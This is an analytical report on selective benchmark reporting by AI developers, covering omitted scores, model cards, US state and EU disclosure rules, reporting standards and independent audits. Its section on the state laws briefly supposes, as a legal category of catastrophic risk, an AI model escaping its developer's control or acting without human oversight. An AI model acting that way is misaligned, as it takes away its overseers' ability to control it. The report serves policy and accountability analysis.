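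A rival's launch post can supply results that a developer leaves out. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on the coding test DeepSWE and argues that the hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions, but it gives no earlier Claude scores in that section. Two days later, OpenAI listed Fable 5.1's score alongside 69.9% for Fable 5 and 73.7% for Claude Opus 5, showing that the new model had scored lower than both. Anthropic may be right about the grading, but readers needed the earlier models' scores to see why its complaint mattered.

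Independent leaderboards also help show which results are left out. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis confirmed that the model led on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, but also listed tests of physics reasoning and factual knowledge on which Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead. Leaderboards can't help with a model that outsiders can't use. As *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out, nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

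Companies sometimes leave tasks out of a benchmark when they calculate a score. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs for those tasks failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. It also left out 16 of the 1,251 tasks in Harvey's legal benchmark because of faulty data, and says it identified them before testing. The timing matters because a company that removes tasks after seeing the results can remove the ones its model failed.

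A similar exclusion affects OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI noted Fable's score leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. Including them could widen or narrow the gap.

### The missing GDPval score

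OpenAI created GDPval to compare models with human professionals, and at first it used the results to promote its own models. The table below shows what OpenAI reported at later launches.

| Release | GDPval or related result from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 70.9% on GDPval |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% on GDPval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | A rating of 1,747.8 on GDPval-AA v2 |
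| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Apparently none |

Fortune (2025) reported the GPT-5.2 figure, which includes ties. The figure matches the result Epoch AI later listed for the model at extra-high effort. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), which called it a record.

In July, OpenAI replaced its own test with Artificial Analysis' version. This was an improvement in some ways, because an outsider ran the test and OpenAI published a narrow loss, with Sol 12 points behind Fable 5. But language models judged the work, and OpenAI's table had no row for human professionals.

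In September, OpenAI reported no results for Astra on either version of GDPval, although it was making a much larger claim about the model. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with those words. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval is the company's most direct test of part of that definition.

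The launch post's table of professional work gives no human score in any of its seven rows. Astra got 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks, for example, but readers can't tell from the table how a competent employee would score. The post does compare Astra with people on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark uses abstract games rather than professional work.

OpenAI does not explain the missing score in the post. Saturation is a plausible reason. Between December and April, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's best reported model fell short of the expert dropped from 29.1% to 15.1%. If that share had halved again by September, Astra would have scored about 92%. The standard version of GPT-5.5 had also beaten the more expensive Pro version, which suggests that the test was no longer good at ranking strong models. Because GDPval's experts often disagree, a difference of a few points near the top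 would also be hard to interpret.

Saturation alone doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped GDPval, because it kept other tests with even higher scores. Astra's launch post reports 96.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where Sol had already scored 97.5%.

OpenAI may not have had time for expert grading. Grading a model as thoroughly as in the first round of GDPval would take one expert about a year. Many experts can share the work, but a company rushing to launch a model might still skip it or publish before it is finished. If that was the reason, OpenAI could have said so in a one-sentence note.

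A disappointing score could also explain the missing result. A score above 84.9% would have been useful publicity for a claim about AGI, so its absence is a little suspicious. But OpenAI published other results in which Astra trailed Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, Astra was 4.5 points behind. Saturation combined with the cost of grading seems the most likely explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

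OpenAI does not seem to have resumed reporting GDPval with GPT-6.2, although a comparison with professionals would have suited the launch post's opening heading, "A new standard for professional work". The professional-work results that Newsroom America reports come from Agents' Last Exam and a version of Harvey's legal benchmark, but its summary may have left out a GDPval score that appears further down in OpenAI's tables. The system card is unlikely to include one, since OpenAI organises its capability results there around biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

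Readers can look up a related result. Artificial Analysis rates Astra on an index that includes GDPval-AA v2.1, so Astra presumably has a GDPval-AA rating, but that rating doesn't compare Astra with a professional.

The scale can also shift within one version of the benchmark. On GDPval-AA v2, Sol and Fable 5 are both rated about 37 points lower in Anthropic's September card than in OpenAI's July post, but the gap between them is 12 points in both.

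### OpenAI's July and September tables

GDPval-AA was one of many tests that OpenAI dropped between the two launch posts. Of the 39 rows of results in the July post for GPT-5.6, 18 do not appear in the September post for Astra. The other 21 do, counting Terminal-Bench, which moved from version 2.1 to 4.0.

Some of these omissions are easy to explain. Five of the 18 rows were about AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved four of those tests to Astra's system card, and the fifth was an index that combined several such tests. Sol had already scored 96.7% on a set of hacking challenges, leaving little room to measure improvement. A corrected final version of Toolathlon, a test of using office and web tools, had come out in June, which is a good reason to retire results from the old one.

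The omission of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, is harder to explain. Sol scored 64.6% on it in July, against 80% for Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's models had plenty of room to improve, and the comparison made Anthropic look much better. The test may have been too flawed to be a good guide, but OpenAI gives no reason in the September post for leaving it out.

A rough check for cherry-picking is whether OpenAI was more likely to drop tests it had been losing. In July, Sol trailed the best rival in nine rows, and OpenAI later dropped five of them (56%). Sol led in 17 rows, and OpenAI dropped six of those (35%). OpenAI therefore dropped a larger share of its losses, but a difference at least this large would still occur about 28% of the time if it had chosen rows without regard to who was winning.

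This check can't clear OpenAI either. There are few rows, and some measure similar things. More importantly, OpenAI chose the September rows knowing how Astra had done, while outsiders have only Sol's results to go by. Astra could have done badly on a test that Sol had led.

Older scores can also disappear when a company replaces them with new ones. Sol's September score differs from its July score in 11 of the 21 rows that carried over. Some of the changes have an obvious reason. Its Terminal-Bench score fell from 88.8% to 37.3% because version 4.0 is a different and much harder test. But its score on SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity test, rose from 71.2% to 79.1% without a footnote. Someone who reads only the later post wouldn't know that OpenAI had reported the lower score.

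### Counting 212 benchmarks

METR reports that Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks for its assessment of Mythos 5.1. The capabilities chapter of the model's public card (chapter 8) names only 37, or 39 if the two separately scored variants of both protein design and laboratory protocols are counted individually. Adding the four cybersecurity tests in chapter 3 and the internal engineering test in chapter 2 makes 44, and there are also several biology tests.

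Anthropic may not have run all 212 tests on Mythos 5.1, because METR's sentence refers to information about "Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models". METR also doesn't say how it counted the tests. Chapter 8 has 37 benchmarks, including one knowledge test in 42 languages and another in 11, and the total would be 88 if each language counted as a separate benchmark. The difference between 212 and 37 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic hid about 170 results for Mythos 5.1.

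The two lists may not overlap completely, because outside organisations produced some of the scores in the card and Anthropic may not have given those to METR. The larger list probably includes internal tests, older tests and perhaps early versions of tests that Anthropic later replaced. Many of them would be of little interest to a buyer.

Anthropic's capability index also gives some indication of how many scores the company had. The card lists Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 with "n=46", which is presumably the number of benchmarks used. For the older Mythos 5, n is 97. Anthropic doesn't explain in that section why the newer model's value is based on fewer than half as many. It may have dropped old tests or not finished running all of them on the new model.

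Despite these uncertainties, METR almost certainly saw many results that the public did not. This matters because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's information. If the unpublished scores included a surprising jump on research tasks, METR could take it into account, but a reader of the card could not. A list of the 212 names, showing which models Anthropic had tested on each, would make the two counts comparable without revealing any scores.

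### Releases without a card

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. The launch post reported benchmark results, including 54.6% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but the release included much less evidence about the model's safety.

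OpenAI had an argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a full card. It already had more capable reasoning models, and writing a full card for every minor release takes time that its staff could spend testing the most dangerous models. In May 2025, a month after the release, it also published a web page of safety results that included some of the missing results for GPT-4.1.

Exempting models that are not at the frontier is a problem because a smaller model can match the flagship in the abilities that matter. In OpenAI's July 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs half as much as the flagship, Sol, solved 67.8% of OpenAI's research debugging problems, against 68.3% for Sol. On the test of speeding up a small model's training, Terra scored 14.5% and Sol scored 9.69%. Without separate results, readers would probably have assumed that Terra was well behind Sol on AI research.

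OpenAI now documents more of its smaller releases. Its GPT-5.6 card covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol, the August update had its own card, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna got an appendix to Astra's card. An appendix is a sensible format for a smaller model if the company runs the tests on which that model might differ from the flagship.

### Evidence from many developers

A few launch posts can't show how common selective reporting is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) measured it across many developers, but on a chatbot leaderboard rather than in model cards. The study analysed about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The data covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

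Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

As with effort settings, luck alone can decide which version scores best. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard error of ten points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. A reader who sees only that score can't correct for the selection without knowing how many versions the company tried.

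Selection could also inflate the scores in a model card, since a company can choose among checkpoints, harnesses and effort settings. But a leaderboard with public votes differs from a set of coding tasks, so we can't use the leaderboard study to estimate how large the effect is in model cards. To measure it, researchers would need to compare published scores with the complete internal results from several developers.

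### Replies to the charge of cherry-picking

Companies have good reasons to leave out some results. For example, old tests become less informative, and OpenAI's switch to a newer version of Terminal-Bench shows that replacing one can be honest. On version 2.1, Sol's 88.8% was the best single-agent score in OpenAI's July table. On version 4.0, OpenAI reported 37.3% for the same model, well below Anthropic's score. Keeping the old version would have made OpenAI's models look better but given readers less information.

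When a developer replaces a test, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Anthropic handled this well with OSWorld 2.0 by rerunning Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the updated tasks, so readers could compare them with Fable 5.1 under the same conditions. Astra's launch post had no such replacement for GDPval, so the defence that the old test was no longer informative is weaker there, even if GDPval scores were close to the maximum.

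Some results could also help attackers, but this is usually a reason to withhold details and not the score, which is of little use to an attacker on its own. Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities while OpenAI was running its own version of ExploitBench. OpenAI published Astra's score of 39.0% without instructions for the attack, and said it was reporting the vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers.

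Anthropic's unpublished measures of research speed are a harder case because the numbers could help competitors, though Anthropic could still publish a range. Publishing a GDPval score carries no such risk, because it would show only how well a model does tasks such as writing insurance reports or drawing stage plans.

A table of 212 scores would take up fewer than six pages at 40 rows to a page. Longer cards are harder to read, but the appendix of the Fable 5.1 card already includes about five pages of interview questions on model welfare and a list of websites that the model could not visit during one test. Anthropic could also publish the scores as a spreadsheet, which most readers would never need to open.

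A complete table would create a different problem, because people would search it for bad news. If a new model were exactly as good as its predecessor on all 212 tests, and each test had a 5% chance of showing a false decline, about 11 would show one. Journalists and rivals could then cite only those. Listing the number of attempts and a margin of error in each row would help, though some people would ignore them.

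Anthropic's card also shows that a company can publish unfavourable results but give them less prominence. Another model beats Fable 5.1 in five of the summary table's 14 rows. But Fable 5.1 also did worse than an earlier Claude model on DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Toolathlon, and the table leaves out all three. The Toolathlon result, 77.8% against 80.6% for Opus 5, appears 27 pages later. Anthropic didn't move only bad results further back, since the table also omits CursorBench, where Fable 5.1 had the best score.

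A company could answer most suspicions of selective reporting by choosing a core set of tests before it knows the new model's scores and reporting all the results at launch. It could still add tests that show off the model's strengths. If it dropped a core test, it would explain why and run the test alongside its replacement once. OpenAI already explains in a footnote why it left the Fable models out of three life-science tests, and it could have explained what happened to GDPval in a footnote of the same length.

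## What laws and reporting standards require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules on what developers of frontier models must report. None of these rules requires a company to publish its score on an economic benchmark, so OpenAI could leave GDPval out of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The rules are about severe risks, and they apply to agent tests mainly when a company uses the results as evidence of such a risk. Researchers have proposed reporting standards that cover all kinds of tests, but following them is voluntary.

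### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Giving an evaluator such as METR early access does not count as deployment.

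Every developer of such a model has to state basic facts, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can put all of this in a system card.

The clause on evaluators is easy to satisfy. A developer does not have to use an outside evaluator for each model, and when it does use one, it can report the findings in its own words. OpenAI's single paragraph on METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol is probably enough, even though it left out all three of METR's estimates. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties, so a company that never used any would have to explain that choice in its framework.

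New York's law is very similar to California's. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are nearly identical to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail", and California's text lacks those words.

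New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could probably require developers to report the harness and number of attempts used in a cyberattack test without a new law. California's legislature did not give its agency a similar general power over transparency reports.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many duties begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 2028 start date for the framework and the audit but none for the transparency report, which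 is presumably due from 2027. If so, large developers will have to spend a year summarising assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires them to have a framework.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that people can check companies' claims more easily. The requirement doesn't cover the rest of the card.

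| Rule | Models covered | In force | Report due | Later reports | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | January 1, 2026 | By deployment | For a new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | January 1, 2027 | By deployment | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
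| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | By deployment | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Before release, to the regulator | As risks evolve | Information requests, access to models, recalls |

The Illinois fines in the table come from the engrossed bill, the version that passed the state Senate. In all three states, the fines apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so a public lawsuit over a misleading safety claim would probably worry the company more than the fine.

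### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules come from its AI Act, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with them, according to CSET, a Georgetown research centre. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations another way.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced models, those the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

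A signatory must send the regulator a model report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluations took place. The European Commission's text separately requires a signatory to finish a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, so a delay in the report would not extend the deadline for the assessment.

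Under the Code, a company can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it updated GPT-5.6 without repeating the self-improvement tests. The Code would allow this only if the July results were still appropriate for the new version.

Much of the model report is not public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act, under which developers disclose similar information directly to regulators. The legal site LexBlog lists a commitment to publish summaries of the framework and the model reports "as necessary". European regulators may therefore learn much more about a model than Californian regulators do, but European customers learn no more than anyone else who reads the model card.

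The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026, a year after the obligations began, according to the Future of Life Institute. Frontier models released since then include Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### What the rules reach

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have caused the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

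The state laws therefore do not cover GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A model could replace most freelance animation work without creating a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. The laws also do not count falls in share value towards the $1 billion in property damage.

Agent tests are different because some of them measure a listed danger. OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks do, so a summary of their results belongs in the transparency report. Terminal-Bench results would belong there only if the company used the test under its framework to judge such a risk. It is less clear whether tests of automated AI research belong there. The list includes a model escaping control but not faster research, though a company may treat the two as connected.

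The states require only a summary, even for a cyberattack test, so a developer can comply without giving the number of attempts, the effort setting or a margin of error. The European Commission's chapter more closely reflects how agents work. Its signatories recognise that their assessments should account for the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A company that tested only a bare model at low effort would struggle to defend that as an assessment of a product with tools and a maximum effort setting.

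The state laws do little about evaluation results that arrive after a model's release. METR's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro came 77 days after release, and SB 53 does not require a company to add such a figure to a published report. A developer must publish a new report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company could write that rule so that few updates qualify.

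A late result could still matter if it showed that a published statement was wrong. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would usually cover the original statement, but repeating it after the result came in would be harder to defend. The EU's duty to update the model report applies more directly to such a case, and signatories also have to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market.

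The states require a large developer to send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is useful because it can cover models that a company uses internally before launch. But the summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so they can inform officials without informing readers of the model card.

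Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. However, a result that a company never put in the document does not count as a redaction, and much evidence can exist outside a card, as with the 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic gave METR.

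### Proposed reporting standards

Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with standard forms. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and sorts their complaints into three groups. Readers often can't repeat a test, can't find or understand its results, or can't hold anyone responsible for them. Mitchell and colleagues designed the original model cards before general-purpose models existed and did not require a benchmark, prompt and metric for each ability, so the cards help less than they might.

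An EvalCard is a short table that requires developers to list the types of input and output and the languages tested. For each ability, the developer names the benchmark and metric, and reports the score without worked examples in the prompt separately from scores with other kinds of prompting. Safety test results are reported the same way. An entry for an outside risk assessment gives the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link, and everything else goes in footnotes.

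Dhar and colleagues also want developers to link the card from wherever people get the model, including the documentation for programmers. They want readers to be able to challenge a claim through a form, with a named team and a published timetable for answers. None of the change logs in recent cards includes such a process. OpenAI's log records a correction to Astra's medical scores, for example, but an outsider who suspected the error would have had no set procedure for reporting it.

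The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate and much larger project. It started from 748 papers, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. These cover an evaluation from design and preparation through testing to maintenance and publication. They include registering the plan in advance, checking whether the model has seen the questions, recording the settings of each run and making the results possible to replicate. Anka Reuel is also one of the two Stanford researchers who criticised the missing details in Astra's system card.

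Long checklists tend to fail because developers don't fill them in, so Reuel and colleagues built software that collects most of the information from existing databases. A card remains usable even when many of its fields are empty. The software flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and results that differ between sources. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score.

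Their paper compares the system with 15 earlier standards and tools, including audit cards and STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests. In their assessment, STREAM and audit cards each cover part of what a report should contain, but neither stores data from test runs or monitors what companies publish. Still, a narrow standard may be easier to put into law than a general one. Chemical and biological weapons are already on the states' list of catastrophic risks, and a regulator that wanted more than a bare summary could start by listing the fields it expects a report to include.

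### A worked example

The table applies the EvalCards form to one agent result, the 55.8% that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| EvalCards field | Entry for this result |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Text, through a command line |
| Language | Presumably English |
| Ability | Technical work in a terminal |
| Benchmark | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks |
| Metric | Average success rate over 990 attempts |
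| Score without worked examples | 55.8%, presumably |
| Score with other prompting | None |
| Outside risk assessment | None for this score; METR assessed AI research risk for the related Mythos 5.1 |
| Footnotes | Claude Code as the harness, maximum effort, 15 attempts per task, Fable's safeguards active |

Anthropic's card supplies nearly all the information requested on the form, but the form is poorly suited to agent evaluations. It has a column for worked examples in the prompt, which hardly matter in these evaluations, but none for the harness, the effort setting or the limits on time and tokens. The facts that most affect an agent's score therefore remain in the footnotes, where companies already put them.

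The form would still have shown a difference between the two companies, because OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the number of attempts or the harness for Astra's score on the same test. If an agent version of the form had a required box for each, readers would quickly see those omissions.

Reuel and colleagues take another approach, identifying every score by its family of related benchmarks, any composite index, the individual benchmark, the part of it that the model took and the scoring rule. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. In the original source, that score is the accuracy of answers in the advanced part of a 500-question version, as run by Artificial Analysis.

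An address like this would clear up some of the confusion around Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. Free Systems' index of model cards lists 99.9 for Astra with the label "human-relative efficiency", so readers can at least tell that the figure isn't the share of games won. Adding "semi-private set" would specify which games. But the 62.7% result has the same address, because the two results differ only in the harness and the effort setting. The software could flag that difference only if someone had recorded it.

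### How complete real reports are

Dhar and colleagues tried the form on models with published results. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, they could give a metric for all nine capability tests but not for the one safety test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they had no safety tests to enter, and six of the 11 capability tests had published scores but no stated metric. Neither model had an outside risk assessment. Both are small models with downloadable weights, so they are not a fair sample of what frontier developers publish.

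In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields in the paper's scheme.

Where developers and outsiders had reported the same kind of result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for repeating the test and developers had filled in none. The zero may exaggerate the problem, because the test data come from a community database, and a setting that a developer mentions only in a long PDF can easily be missing from it. Anthropic's card, for instance, gives the effort setting for Terminal-Bench, but the software can't count it until someone copies it into the database. Still, details that are hard to find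 in a long PDF are of limited use for comparing thousands of models.

The figures on replication are more worrying. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 also differ by more than this threshold.

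A single published score is therefore less certain than it looks, even if the developer ran the test many times. A margin of error based on 990 attempts in one harness does not include the variation between harnesses, which may well be larger.

### Independent audits

Better reporting forms still depend on developers to fill them in honestly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification, officials may be able to enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. It quotes California's expert report, which drew on the history of the tobacco industry to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient".

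According to the California Assembly's committee analysis *SB 53*, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement in its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

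Illinois will require an audit from January 2028, two years earlier than California's draft would. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, though the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

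The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether all its scores are right. But compliance includes following the company's own framework and not making misleading claims about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore compare a summary of cyberattack tests with the full results to see whether the company had withheld any scores, which outside readers of the card can't do. The audit would not cover a missing GDPval score.

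In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more ambitious audits, which would verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions, all of which a model-by-model evaluation can miss.

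The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second level, the auditor uses more private information and relies less on the company's statements. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels. METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic came after the paper and looks closer to the second level than a ten-day test does.

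Some of the writers work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. The writers also use these examples to answer the objection about secrecy. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that no outsider may see.

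That answer works better for the auditor than for the public. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and an Illinois company will be able to redact its audit report, even the copy that goes to the attorney general. Readers would have to trust the auditor's conclusion, so the auditor's independence matters more than it would if everyone could see the evidence.

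Under the Illinois rules, the developer chooses its auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

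Cost is a weak objection to audits for companies of this size. METR's investigation took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. If a full audit took twenty times as much work, and each year of work cost $500,000, it would cost about $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois requires to have an audit, and far less for the largest. Finding enough qualified people is the harder problem, and money alone won't solve it by 2028. If demand grows faster than the supply of experts, audits could easily become the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

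A better objection is that models change too quickly for annual audits. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, an annual audit would cover several generations of models, most of them out of date by the time the report appeared. Brundage and colleagues accept that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in between.

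This division suits agent results fairly well, because the way a company chooses its tests, counts its attempts and decides what to publish probably changes more slowly than its models do. An auditor who had examined that process once could give readers some reason to trust the next card, even if nobody outside the company had yet tested the model it describes.
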